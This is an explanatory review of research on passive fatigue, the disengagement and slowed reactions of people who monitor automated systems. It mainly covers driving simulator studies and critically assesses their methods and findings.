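# Passive fatigue: how supervising reliable automation tires people

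## What is passive fatigue?

Passive fatigue is the tiredness that researchers attribute to watching a system work instead of doing the work oneself. Its signs are low alertness and a loss of interest in the task, and the usual example is a driver in a car that drives itself. *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation of this at the University of Cincinnati. Students sat for fifty minutes, without their phones or watches, in a simulator that controlled both speed and steering. They had to press the turn-signal control if either of two red diamonds on the screen turned into a downward arrow, which would mean the automation had failed, but neither diamond ever changed.

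In 2001, the human-factors psychologists Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock divided the fatigue that tasks cause into active and passive forms. Active fatigue, as quoted by Saxby and colleagues, results from "continuous and prolonged, task-related psychomotor adjustment". Ordinary driving is a good example. *Fatigue States are Multidimensional* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate that an hour on an American interstate takes over 1,000 changes of acceleration and about as many steering corrections. Passive fatigue results from "system monitoring with either rare or even no overt perceptual-motor requirements", so the person has to keep watching but hardly ever has to move.

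Desmond and Hancock thought that drivers mostly experienced active fatigue, which comes from making thousands of small corrections. They predicted that once automation made those corrections, drivers would instead develop passive fatigue from no longer having to make them. This matters for safety because carmakers promote automation as a way to lower the driver's workload. Lowering workload is a sensible remedy for active fatigue, but it would not relieve passive fatigue and might cause it.

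Their definition mentions monitoring but does not require full automation. A lorry driver on a straight, empty road also watches a great deal and does little. Researchers still use the term in this wider sense. In *Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms* (2026), Zhang, Fang and colleagues induced what they call passive fatigue with 80 minutes of monotonous motorway driving. The eleven men in the study used cruise control whenever they could, but they still had to steer. The timescale has also shortened. Desmond and Hancock described a state that builds up over hours of apparently doing nothing, while the longest of the Cincinnati drives lasted fifty minutes.

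### How automation turns an operator into a monitor

People supervised automated machines before there were self-driving cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this job in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must check that the automatic system is working correctly and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not. Operators have these duties because they were left over after automation, not because people are good at them.

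The more reliable a system is, the less often its operator has to intervene. If the machine fails once a year, the operator intervenes once a year and spends the rest of the time monitoring a system that is working normally. Citing laboratory work from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that alarms would have to monitor the system, but asked who would notice a broken alarm. She added that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not reliably help, since people can copy down numbers without paying attention to them.

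The monitor has so little to do partly because the automation is reliable, but also because a person cannot follow each decision as the computer makes it. Plants install a control computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even a conscientious monitor who wants to be busy may find little to check.

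Bainbridge called the job of supervising automation "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She wrote mainly about skill and attention. Desmond and Hancock added the idea that such a job produces its own kind of fatigue.

The same change has since reached many other occupations. *Operators' Load Monitoring and Management* (Kale, Rohács and Rohács, 2020) describes drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers and production managers as moving from active control to passive monitoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

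### Workload, underload, engagement and vigilance

In this literature, workload usually means how demanding a person finds a task. It differs from the amount of work in the task, which some authors call task load. Two drivers on the same road can report different workloads.

The standard way to measure workload is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. According to NASA, the overall score is a weighted average of the six. Researchers often simplify this. Saxby and colleagues (2013), for example, took the unweighted mean of six ratings from 0 to 10. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) describes the first three scales as concerning what the task demands of the person, and the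 other three as concerning how the person and the task interact. This division matters for monitoring because someone watching a faultless machine could rate physical demand near zero but effort or frustration quite high, and a single average would hide the difference.

Underload is a level of demand so low that it harms the operator's state or performance. Many researchers describe the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, in which people do best when workload is moderate. The review *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes it this way, with boredom, low vigilance and more errors at the low end. However, because underload is defined by the harm it does, the claim that "underload harms performance" is true by definition and explains nothing. To test whether low demand is harmful, a researcher has to set the demand first, for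 instance by automating the steering, and measure the harm separately.

The case for passive fatigue rests mostly on measurements of task engagement. These come from the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ), which has 96 questions about mood, motivation and thinking that people answer before and after a task. In *Fundamental dimensions of subjective state in performance settings*, Matthews, Campbell and colleagues (2002) analysed which of its scales rise and fall together and found three groups. Task engagement covers energy, motivation and concentration. Distress covers tension, unpleasant mood and low confidence. Worry covers self-focus, low self-esteem and intruding thoughts about the task or other things. Researchers express the scores in standard deviations of a large reference sample, so a change of −1 means that a person's engagement was one of those standard deviations lower after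 the task than before it.

None of these three scores is called "fatigue". Saxby and colleagues treat a loss of engagement as the nearest equivalent. They expect a large loss in passive fatigue, and a smaller loss together with a rise in distress in active fatigue. This is a reasonable way to measure fatigue, but when a paper that uses the DSSQ reports that "passive fatigue increased", it means that people reported less energy, motivation and concentration.

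The vigilance decrement is the decline over time in how well people detect rare signals during a continuous watch. Researchers measure it by counting missed signals or timing responses, not by asking people how they feel. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, call it a common indicator of fatigue. But it can mislead, because someone may report having lost all interest and still catch every signal, and someone else may miss signals while feeling fresh.

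### Boredom, sleepiness and complacency

Three neighbouring ideas get mixed up with passive fatigue, partly because the same long, quiet drive can produce all of them at once.

Boredom is a feeling about the task. A rested clerk who copies addresses by hand all morning may be thoroughly bored without being short of sleep, and has no automation to supervise or trust, so neither passive fatigue nor complacency is involved. In principle, passive fatigue can also occur without boredom. A test driver could find a new automated car fascinating and still notice, after an hour of watching it, that energy and concentration have drained away. The two are much harder to separate in the data. When Saxby and colleagues pooled the 288 drivers of their 2007 paper, boredom after the drive correlated at −.68 with task engagement, and they conceded that their boredom scale might be redundant. Tiredness and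 the other kinds of fatigue they measured correlated less strongly with engagement, at between −.21 and −.49. On this evidence, boredom is the related state that the DSSQ separates least well from passive fatigue.

Sleepiness is a need for sleep. It depends mainly on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day, so it can occur without automation or a dull task. *Generalizing ECG-based fatigue detection across fatigue-induction paradigms using deep learning* uses recordings of 14 people who had been awake for 28 to 30 hours. They were not supervising anything, and anyone awake that long would need sleep just as much while playing an absorbing game. A nap should cure sleepiness, but it is far less clear whether one would help a well-rested person who has watched a machine for too long.

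Researchers do not always separate passive fatigue from sleepiness. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) reports on 40 people who talked with a voice assistant during automated driving on a test track, and presents the assistant as a way to reduce passive fatigue. Participants rated their alertness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a single question with answers from 1 (extremely alert) to 9. A better score on that scale cannot show whether the conversation relieved passive fatigue or sleepiness.

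Fatigue and sleepiness can also occur together in practice, although Coyne (2025), in *Merging psychology and technology*, distinguishes driver fatigue from drowsiness. In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) put people through a 50-minute automated drive with nothing else to do. Fatigue rose, 80% of the participants also showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. One plausible explanation is that a quiet task reveals a need for sleep that a busier one would have masked. A study by NASA's Fatigue Countermeasures Lab likewise suggests that the passive role in a partly automated car can make drivers more susceptible to sleepiness, especially when they are already short of sleep.

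Complacency means checking too little because one trusts the system. It is a behaviour, and people can be complacent while wide awake and interested. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, describes how a user may keep prompting an agent, reviewing its output and approving its actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. Such a user is busy and may even enjoy the work. Conversely, a supervisor who distrusts the machine, and so looks at it every few seconds, may be worn out by the end of the shift.

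### Three claims in one

People who say that supervising automation causes passive fatigue, and that passive fatigue is dangerous, are making three claims. Any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

The first claim is that monitoring produces the state. Testing it requires a comparison group that drives manually for the same time on the same road, because people feel worse after most long drives. *Mind the road* compared partially automated with manual driving in a simulator, using a sleepiness scale on which 5 means sleepy but with no difficulty staying awake. Ratings rose from 2.61 at the start to 4.71 after the automated drive and 4.29 after the manual drive, and the difference between the two drives was not statistically significant. A test of the claim also needs to measure both engagement and sleepiness.

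The second claim is that passive fatigue differs in kind from other fatigue. It might instead be mild ordinary tiredness, named for the setting in which it occurs. If Desmond and Hancock are right, monitoring and overload should produce different profiles on the same questionnaire, and perhaps different effects in the body. As of May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still considered it unclear whether active and passive fatigue are two processes or two intensities of one.

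The third is that the state harms performance. Low engagement is self-reported, and people who feel drained can often compensate by trying harder, at least for a while. Saxby and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which a parked van pulled out in front of drivers who had just taken back control. Even a slow reaction would not prove that fatigue was the cause, since other things can also slow a person who has been watching. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Drivers who take over from automation get no such preparation, and may brake late simply because they don't yet have a full picture of the road.

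## Does supervising automation produce a different state from active driving?

In *Fatigue and automation-induced impairments in simulated driving performance* (1998), Desmond, Hancock and Monette had people drive a simulator by hand and also sit in it while it drove itself. When the car suddenly drifted, drivers recovered less well if the automation had just failed than if they had been steering all along. But they felt more tired after both drives than before them.

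The same three researchers describe what appears to be this experiment more fully in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Forty drivers completed both 40-minute drives. In the manual drive, a gust of wind pushed the car towards the right-hand edge of its lane three times. In the automated drive, drivers kept their hands off the wheel while the system was working. It failed three times, and the car veered off by the same amount as in the manual drive. After each failure, the driver had to steer for three minutes until the system came back.

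Desmond and colleagues measured heading error, the average angle between the car's direction and the road's. In the first 20 seconds after the drift began, the error was larger when the automation had failed than when the wind had blown (t(39) = 5.07, p < .001).

The difference appeared after both early and late failures. Drivers had had less time to tire before the early ones, so fatigue is not the obvious explanation. Drivers in the automated car also had to reach for the wheel, so in a second study 11 drivers kept their hands on it throughout. Heading error was again larger after a failure. The sample was small, but the result suggests that hand position was not the whole problem. The drivers may not have been following the road closely enough to know what correction the car needed, or they may have trusted the system to make it.

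Trust can have this effect. De Waard and Brookhuis, in another chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua, describe a simulator experiment in which an automated car failed to detect a vehicle merging very close in front and gave no audible warning. Half of the drivers did nothing, and another 14% responded very late. Many said afterwards that they were surprised the system had not reacted, which seems to reflect misplaced confidence more than tiredness.

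The questionnaires from the 40 drivers showed little sign of a separate state. After each drive, people reported more tension, anger, boredom and intruding thoughts, and less energy, concentration and motivation. The only difference Desmond and colleagues reported was that manual driving caused more physical fatigue. They concluded that monitoring an automated car may cause as much fatigue as a long, monotonous manual drive.

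However, a monotonous manual drive might itself cause passive fatigue in the wider sense of the term. If so, the experiment compared two forms of passive fatigue. Testing whether underload and overload tire people differently requires a drive that is tiring because it is demanding.

### Wind gusts against automation

Saxby and colleagues included such a drive in their 2013 experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned 108 students to one of three conditions. One group sat in the fully automated car and watched the two red diamonds. A second group drove through frequent gusts of wind, which forced them to keep correcting their steering and speed. The control group drove normally, without gusts. Each student drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes, with 12 students in each of the nine combinations of condition and duration.

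Everyone travelled the same ten-minute route of hills and curves, with oncoming traffic but no other vehicle in their own lane. The longer drives repeated it three or five times. The researchers changed the farms, schools and shopping centres beside the road each time so that dull scenery would not tire people by itself.

Besides the DSSQ and the workload ratings, the students answered questions about appraisal and coping. Appraisal is a person's judgment of whether a task is frightening (threat), stimulating (challenge) or likely to get out of control (uncontrollability). Coping is how the person responds to the task. They may make every effort to meet its goals (task-focused coping), become preoccupied with their own emotions (emotion-focused coping) or stay detached (avoidance).

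Besides the differences in engagement and distress, Saxby and colleagues predicted that automation would lower challenge and that people would respond by detaching themselves from the task. They expected the gusts to make people feel threatened and out of control, and they expected all of these effects to grow with time.

The table compares the gust and automation groups with the students who drove normally. The last column gives an effect size, partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in scores associated with the type of drive, after excluding variation associated with the other factors in the analysis. By a common rule of thumb, .06 is a medium effect and .14 a large one. For engagement and distress, it measures how much the change from before to after the drive depended on the type of drive.

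| Measure | Wind gusts compared with normal driving | Automation compared with normal driving | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher | Lower | .47 |
| Task engagement | Higher | Lower | .23 |
| Distress | Higher | No significant difference | .13 |
| Threat | Higher | No significant difference | .20 |
| Challenge | Higher | Lower | .27 |
| Uncontrollability | Higher | No significant difference | .34 |
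| Task-focused coping | Higher | No significant difference | .06 |
| Emotion-focused coping | Higher | No significant difference | .25 |
| Avoidance | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not significant |

The workload result mainly confirms that the conditions worked as intended, since steering through gusts is harder than watching two diamonds. The engagement result is more informative. Engagement fell in all three groups, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. In separate analyses of each group, the fall was largest with automation (effect size .74), smaller with normal driving (.32) and smallest with gusts (.14).

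People who supervised the automation ended up disengaged but no more distressed than ordinary drivers, while people who drove in the wind ended up distressed but still engaged. Desmond and Hancock's theory predicts this pattern, which would not appear if the groups differed only in how much they had of a single kind of tiredness.

It is less clear that both states are fatigue. Measured by loss of engagement, the students who drove in wind gusts were less fatigued than those who drove normally. Saxby and colleagues described the wind-gust task as "as much stressful as fatiguing". The experiment may therefore have compared fatigue with stress rather than two kinds of fatigue. The researchers also cautioned that active and passive fatigue need not be discrete states, and might be regions of a continuous range in which people combine different responses to a task.

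### Automation compared with normal driving

For anyone deciding whether to automate a car, the useful comparison is with normal driving, not with driving in wind. Saxby and colleagues found fewer differences in this comparison. Automation lowered workload, engagement and challenge, but no other measure differed significantly.

The prediction about coping failed. Students in the automated car lost energy and interest, but they said they tried as hard as ordinary drivers to meet the goals of the task, and they were no more likely to detach themselves from it. Task-focused coping was the most common kind in all three groups.

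Students found normal driving quite challenging after ten minutes, but after 50 minutes they found it about as unchallenging as students in the automated car did. (The paper's general discussion attributes this decline to the automation group, which contradicts its own results.) However, normal driving felt more demanding the longer it lasted, whereas workload in the automated car stayed low. An ordinary driver on a quiet road may lose interest much as someone supervising automation does, but feel that the job is getting harder.

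The evidence that passive fatigue sets in quickly is weaker than later summaries imply. Matthews writes in the lecture slides *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention* that passive fatigue produces a rapid loss of engagement. Engagement does seem to fall earlier with automation in the graph, but the difference among the three groups in how engagement changed over time was not statistically significant. Each point on the graph also represents a different set of 12 students, because each student filled in the questionnaire only once, at 10, 30 or 50 minutes into the drive.

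Part of the loss of engagement may have been disappointment. The students arrived with engagement 0.31 standard deviations above the norm and distress 0.48 below it, and Saxby and colleagues suggested that they were looking forward to the simulator. Students who came to drive and then had to watch the simulator drive itself could have lost interest for reasons unrelated to fatigue. A commuter on the hundredth trip in an automated car would not have such expectations. The experiment cannot separate disappointment from fatigue, though disappointment alone would not explain why engagement was lower after long drives than after short ones.

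The low workload may also depend on what people have to watch. The two diamonds were easy to see and never changed. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, people had to watch the road for hazards while the car drove itself. They rated this as demanding and distressing, and had trouble staying engaged. If that is typical of serious monitoring, a conscientious supervisor may end up both disengaged and distressed, which matches neither column of the table.

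### The van that pulled out

Saxby and colleagues recruited 168 students for their second experiment, which tested the effect on driving itself. They kept the three conditions but dropped the 50-minute drive, leaving drives of 10 and 30 minutes, with 28 students in each combination of condition and length. They made the gusts stronger and more frequent, and added sandy beaches, bicycle races and tunnels to keep normal driving interesting.

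At the end of the main drive, the wind stopped, the automation switched off and everyone drove manually for four minutes on a flat, straight road. The researchers had told the automation group that they would have to take over if the system failed. About two and a half minutes into this final drive, a parked van pulled out in front of the car.

Students who had come from the automated drive took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds for those who had been driving normally and 1.16 seconds for those who had been driving in the wind. The automation group was significantly slower than each of the other groups, with a partial eta squared of .08. It braked 0.16 seconds later than the normal driving group, a difference of about half a standard deviation. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about four and a half metres in that time.

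Steering responses averaged 1.02 seconds after automation and 0.65 seconds after the wind (partial eta squared .05). No other difference in steering time was significant, so the experiment does not show that automation made drivers slower to swerve than normal driving did.

Lane keeping gave the opposite result. Before the van appeared, the automation group's lane position varied less than that of the group that had driven in the wind (0.75 against 0.89 on the simulator's measure). Judging fatigue by how much a car wanders would therefore have identified the wrong group as fatigued. Saxby and colleagues suggested that a driver who makes fewer small movements may be less ready to make a large one. The wind group may also still have been making the kind of corrections it had needed a few minutes earlier.

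Most of the students in every condition hit the van. Those who had driven in the wind were the most likely to avoid it, followed by those who had driven normally and then those who had watched the automation. None of the 28 students who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car avoided it.

This is the paper's most striking result, but it calls for some caution because so few drivers avoided the van that the researchers could not include drive length in their statistical test. They tested whether the crash rate differed among the three types of drive, with the 10- and 30-minute drives combined, and it did (p < .05). They did not separately test automation against normal driving, or 30 minutes of automation against 10. Because nearly everyone crashed, the emergency is also a poor way to tell alert drivers from tired ones, and the braking times are better evidence.

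### Was it fatigue that slowed the braking?

The design deals fairly well with the rival explanation that people braked late because they were still getting used to being in control. Lane position did vary more in the first 30 seconds, as the automation group took over the steering, which fits Desmond and colleagues' finding that the problem showed up in the first 20 seconds after a failure. But the analysis excluded those 30 seconds, and the van came two minutes later, on a straight road with nothing else in the lane. By then the automation group was steering as steadily as the other drivers.

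Practice is harder to rule out. Students in the other two groups had just used the simulator's wheel and pedals for 10 or 30 minutes. Students in the automation group had used them only for three minutes at the start and for the two and a half minutes before the van appeared, so some of their delay may have come from unfamiliarity with the controls. Their steady lane keeping suggests that the steering wheel wasn't the problem, but it doesn't show whether they were used to the brake.

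After this second experiment, students who had come from automation reported less engagement than students who had driven in wind, but not significantly less than students who had driven normally. The type of drive also had a much smaller effect on engagement than in the first experiment, with a partial eta squared of .05 instead of .23. This is a problem for the explanation that automation slows braking by lowering engagement, because the automation group braked more slowly than the normal drivers without reporting reliably lower engagement.

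The timing of the questionnaire may account for this. In the first experiment, students described how they had felt late in the automated, windy or normal drive. In the second, they described how they had felt in the final four minutes, which were the same for everyone and ended with an emergency. That may be why distress rose by a similar amount in all three groups. Saxby and colleagues replied that the emergency had not raised engagement, since students who had driven for 30 minutes had similar scores at the end of both experiments. But that comparison averages the three types of drive together, so it does not show that the difference between automation and normal driving persisted.

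A fatigue explanation would be stronger if the students who lost the most engagement were also the slowest to brake, but Saxby and colleagues did not report testing this. They also did not report that response times were longer after 30 minutes than after 10. If the delay was already present after 10 minutes, either passive fatigue sets in very quickly or the switch from watching to driving slows people down regardless of how tired they are.

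The researchers also excluded 11 students who never braked from the braking times and 22 who never steered from the steering times. Some of these students probably reacted in the other way, for instance by swerving without braking. But those who never braked may have been the least alert, and the paper does not give the number of exclusions in each group. If most came from the automated car, the true effect is larger than the reported one.

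The researchers measured performance only after the automation had ended, so they could not observe attention failing while people were monitoring. They acknowledged this and suggested giving drivers a second task during the automated drive. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* reports such an experiment, in which people responded to signals while the car drove itself. Their performance began to decline at 40 minutes, after even the longest drive in the van experiment would have ended. This makes it less certain that ten minutes of automation had already tired people, although the two tasks differ enough that both results could be right.

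The students were about 19 years old on average and had held a licence for three and a half years. More experienced drivers might brake sooner, or might trust the automation more. The finding that only passive fatigue impaired responses also comes from drives of half an hour or less, and may not hold for longer ones. Saxby and colleagues warned that active fatigue might become more dangerous over several hours, because engagement was still falling even in the windy condition.

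### What the same group has found since

In *Dangerous intersections?* (Matthews, Neubauer and colleagues, 2019), the Cincinnati researchers and their collaborators review their own simulator studies. They conclude that automated driving "reliably elicits subjective symptoms of passive fatigue" and a loss of alertness that continues after the driver takes over. They also tested whether using a phone would help, but its effects were complex and depended on how they had set up the task.

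Matthews's lecture slides give some of the results behind this. In one follow-up, drivers spent 30 minutes in the automated or the manual condition and then met the van. Automation again lowered engagement, slowed braking and increased the number of crashes. It also lowered engagement in an experiment with 240 drivers and slowed braking in another with 180. Drivers who could choose whether to switch the automation on were slower to steer away from the emergency than those without it. *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* reports that having the choice did not relieve their fatigue.

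The effect on engagement, which was the weakest part of the van experiment, has replicated well. The effect on performance also keeps reappearing, though automation slowed braking in some experiments and steering in another. But all of these results come from one group of collaborators, who tested alertness in much the same way each time. If lack of practice with the brakes explains part of the delay in the van experiment, other experiments using that procedure would have the same error.

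In the slides *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews concludes that even short intervals of automation are hazardous because of passive fatigue. The experiments provide evidence that people respond more slowly after short periods of automation, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the reason.

The results also do not apply to every kind of automation. In the longer set of slides, Matthews describes an earlier experiment in which the same group automated only the car's speed and left the steering to the driver. This reduced distress and workload and improved attention.

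## Is it the automation, the monotony or the time that tires people?

Someone who supervises a self-driving car on an empty motorway could feel tired afterwards from monitoring the machine, looking at a dull road or sitting in one place for an hour. Researchers call these causes confounded because they occur together, so comparing how people feel before and after the drive cannot show which one was responsible.

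Researchers can test whether automation causes the fatigue by having other people drive the same road by hand, but a dull manual drive is tiring too. Desmond and colleagues found little difference between 40 minutes of steering and 40 minutes of watching. In Saxby and colleagues' first experiment, the students who drove manually also lost engagement, though less than those in the automated car.

*Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, a page from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives a quiet motorway and cruise control as examples of low workload. SWOV attributes passive fatigue to drivers having too little to do, not to a lack of things to look at. If that is right, varied scenery should not help much, and automation should tire people more than a dull road alone because it leaves them even less to do.

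### Three levels of automation

In 2023, members of the Cincinnati group published a direct test of the second prediction, *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, in the journal *Safety*. They tested 180 student drivers aged 18 to 30. For the first 40 minutes of a simulated drive, 60 drove manually, 60 steered while the simulator controlled their speed (partial automation), and 60 had full automation. The scenery switched between small towns and cities about every five minutes.

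Drivers in both automated groups watched the two red diamonds used in the earlier experiments. This time, one diamond turned into a triangle about every ten minutes, and the driver had to press the turn signal to reset the automation. The change in shape did not affect how the car drove.

The researchers also had a third of each group play a trivia game, in which an experimenter sitting out of sight asked questions on a topic the driver had picked and said whether the answers were correct. Another third talked to an experimenter on a hands-free phone, mostly about a close call they had once had. The rest did neither. The games and conversations ran from minute 5 to minute 15 and again from minute 30 to minute 40. Everyone then took over full control, and two minutes later the van appeared at the roadside and pulled out.

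The students filled in the Driver Fatigue Questionnaire before and after the drive. The article reports four of its scales: tiredness, muscular fatigue, confusion (which includes daydreaming and being easily distracted) and comfort-seeking (wanting to rest and take things easy). Tiredness rose by 1.13 standard deviations, and the other three by 0.40 to 0.49.

Automation did not add to any of these increases. Its only significant effect was on muscular fatigue, which rose less with full automation, presumably because those drivers did not have to steer. With 60 drivers in each condition, the experiment would probably have detected a difference in tiredness of half a standard deviation, but could have missed a smaller one.

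The groups did differ in how they responded to the van. Three of the 60 manual drivers failed to brake, compared with 10 of the 60 with partial automation and 13 of the 60 with full automation (p < .05 for the difference among the three). The gap between 10 and 13 could easily be chance. Among the drivers who braked, those in both automated groups were slower than the manual drivers, and the effect was about as large as in the 2013 van experiment (partial eta squared .079). In all, 118 of the 180 drivers hit the van, and crash rates were similar at every level of automation.

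These counts also help with a problem in the 2013 experiment, where Saxby and colleagues excluded the students who never braked but didn't report which groups they came from. Here, 23 of the 26 drivers who did not brake were in the automated groups. Average braking times therefore leave out more of the automated drivers and probably understate how much worse they did. But some of the 26 may have swerved instead, so they were not necessarily all slow to notice the van.

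### Tired drivers were not the slow ones

The researchers attribute the slower braking to fatigue because drivers usually need two to five seconds to switch safely from automated to manual driving, and these drivers had been back in control for two minutes.

But how tired drivers felt did not predict how quickly they braked, although those who felt more tired weaved more in their lane, both early and late in the drive. Confusion was the only scale that predicted braking time, and more confused drivers braked faster. The researchers tentatively suggest that confused drivers braked on impulse, while others took a moment to work out what was happening. These correlations leave out the drivers who never braked, who may have been the least alert, but they do not support the idea that automation slowed people by making them feel tired.

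Lack of practice with the brake explains these results better than it explained those from 2013. Drivers with partial automation had steered for 40 minutes, so they had been active and were used to the wheel, but the simulator had controlled their speed, as it had for the fully automated group. Going 40 minutes without using the pedals could therefore explain why both groups were slow to brake. If passivity were the cause, the drivers who had been steering should have been slowed less.

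If automation tires people by leaving them with too little to do, the trivia game and the phone calls should help most in the fully automated car. Both reduced tiredness, but by a similar amount at all three levels of automation. This suggests that they relieved tiredness caused by something common to all the drives, such as their length or lack of events.

Talking also improved lane keeping while it lasted, and more so with partial automation than with manual driving. (Lane keeping did not measure the fully automated group's performance, since the simulator was steering.) But neither activity made drivers brake sooner or reduced muscular fatigue, confusion or comfort-seeking.

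The researchers had also expected automation to be especially hard on people who tire easily. Before the drive, students answered questions about how driving usually affects them, such as whether they become drowsy after several hours at the wheel. Those who described themselves as prone to fatigue became more tired, but no more so with automation than without it.

### The missing engagement scores

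None of this shows whether automation lowered task engagement, the Cincinnati group's usual measure of passive fatigue. Low engagement overlaps with tiredness but is not the same thing. The students also completed the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, but the 2023 article omits those results to focus on the other questionnaire.

*Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle* (Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby, 2014), an earlier conference paper, used part of the same data. It reported that automation lowered task engagement and raised distress, and that the game and the phone reduced both effects. The two publications differ on whether automation was fatiguing. Automation seems to have made people less engaged without making them more tired.

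The loss of engagement fits passive fatigue, but the distress does not. Automation had not raised distress in the first 2013 experiment. The red triangles may explain the difference, because drivers who have to catch an occasional failure signal have more to worry about than drivers who watch two diamonds that never change.

### Does automation tire people sooner?

The 2023 article's explanation for the similar tiredness is that fatigue develops faster with automation but plateaus at about the same level as in manual driving, so 45 minutes was long enough for the manual drivers to become about as tired.

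That is possible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the students rated their fatigue only before and after the drive. Their final ratings would be equal whether the manual drivers had been less tired earlier and then caught up, or had never been less tired.

The article cites the 2013 experiments as evidence that fatigue comes sooner with automation, but in the first experiment the difference in timing was not statistically significant. The second used only drives of 10 and 30 minutes. If automation tires people sooner, the gap in engagement should be widest at those lengths, but it was not significant there either.

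The equal ratings in 2023 may also have a simpler explanation. All the students drove manually for five minutes and encountered a van before they filled in the questionnaire, which may have evened out differences that existed while the automation was on. The same may have happened in the second 2013 experiment. Researchers need measurements taken during the drive to choose between these explanations.

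### Dull and varied roads

Researchers at Liaoning Normal University in China took such measurements and also varied the scenery. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, 48 drivers spent an hour in a simulator, either driving manually or watching the car drive itself. Half of each group travelled along a straight motorway with no buildings, while the other half passed through cities, towns and tunnels and along winding roads. Each combination of driving mode and scenery had only 12 people.

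To limit the effects of ordinary sleepiness, the researchers tested everyone between 9 and 11 in the morning, after a good night's sleep and a day without coffee, tea or alcohol. About once a minute, a picture appeared on the left or right and the driver had to press the brake. The researchers also recorded alpha waves, brain activity at 8 to 13 cycles per second that tends to strengthen when people become drowsy or pay less attention to what is in front of them.

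On the varied road, alpha power was about the same whether people drove or watched. On the dull road, it was higher with automation in the fourth and sixth ten-minute periods, but not in the others. Taken at face value, this means automation had an effect only when the road was also dull. That would count against SWOV's view that scenery matters little, although a varied road also gives someone monitoring the car more to keep track of.

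Drivers responded to the pictures more slowly with automation in the same two periods (1.77 seconds against 1.41 in the fourth, and 1.74 against 1.38 in the sixth), and they missed more pictures or answered them too late. But the researchers did not find that these effects depended on the scenery.

The fatigue questionnaire showed no effect of either automation or scenery, but drivers reported less energy and motivation and more sleepiness over the hour. Their sleepiness ratings rose from 1.7 to 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. On a separate workload questionnaire, drivers rated the varied road as more mentally demanding, while automation had no significant effect.

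The gap opened after half an hour, disappeared for ten minutes and came back. This does not fit the idea that automation tires people sooner and manual drivers then catch up, which would produce an early gap that closes. The researchers suggest that drivers noticed their fatigue and made an effort to stay alert for a while. With so few drivers in each group, the disappearance may also be noise. Drivers also pulled over every ten minutes to rate their workload. These stops broke up the monotony that the experiment was supposed to create and may have affected the results.

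The statistics also contain errors. The article gives identical test results for reaction time and accuracy, which is hardly possible for two different measures. For alpha power, it gives the same result (F = 4.651, p = .038) for all six ten-minute periods on the dull road, including the four where it calls the difference not significant. Readers therefore cannot check the most important finding here, that automation and a dull road have to occur together to tire people.

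The researchers then calculated the level of alpha power above which a driver counts as passively fatigued. They labelled the people who had watched the automation on the dull road as fatigued and those who had driven the same road manually as awake. The threshold can therefore help to tell which kind of drive a person had, but the calculation doesn't show that the people who watched the automation were fatigued.

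### An hour of steering and an hour of watching

In the German experiment in *Mind the road*, each of the 28 drivers did two one-hour drives in a simulator in Oldenburg, one manual and one automated, and the researchers varied the order. Both drives took place at night on a road with no visible scenery, so monotony was the same in both.

The manual and automated drivers also had the same monitoring task. A parked car appeared every four to six seconds, and drivers had to press a button whenever one stuck out into the lane. Sharing the task is useful because in most such experiments, people who drive manually have nothing equivalent to monitor.

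However, this experiment compared watching with fairly busy steering rather than with an ordinary quiet drive. In the manual drive, the simulator kept the speed at 80 km/h, so drivers only had to steer, which would have counted as partial automation in the 2023 experiment. Gusts of wind also hit the car every 12 to 15 seconds, some strong enough to push it more than a metre sideways.

Alpha power and eye closure were higher with automation than with manual driving. The eye-closure measure was more than twice as high in the first ten minutes and about three times as high in the last ten.

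Manual drivers did not catch up on either measure. Alpha power rose quickly and then levelled off in both drives, but it stayed higher with automation, and the gap did not change significantly over the hour. The difference in eye closure fluctuated and was largest at the end. These results are evidence against the explanation in the 2023 article, at least if the two measures reflect the same kind of fatigue as its questionnaire.

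The differences in alpha power and eye closure may not reflect fatigue, because both were already present in the first ten minutes, when people had had little time to tire. Someone who is correcting for gusts has to keep looking at the lane and moving their hands, which could keep alpha power and eye closure down even if they are already tired. A gap that is present from the start and barely changes looks more like an immediate effect of steering than a build-up of fatigue. Fatigue is a more plausible explanation for the eye closure results, since that gap was widest after an hour.

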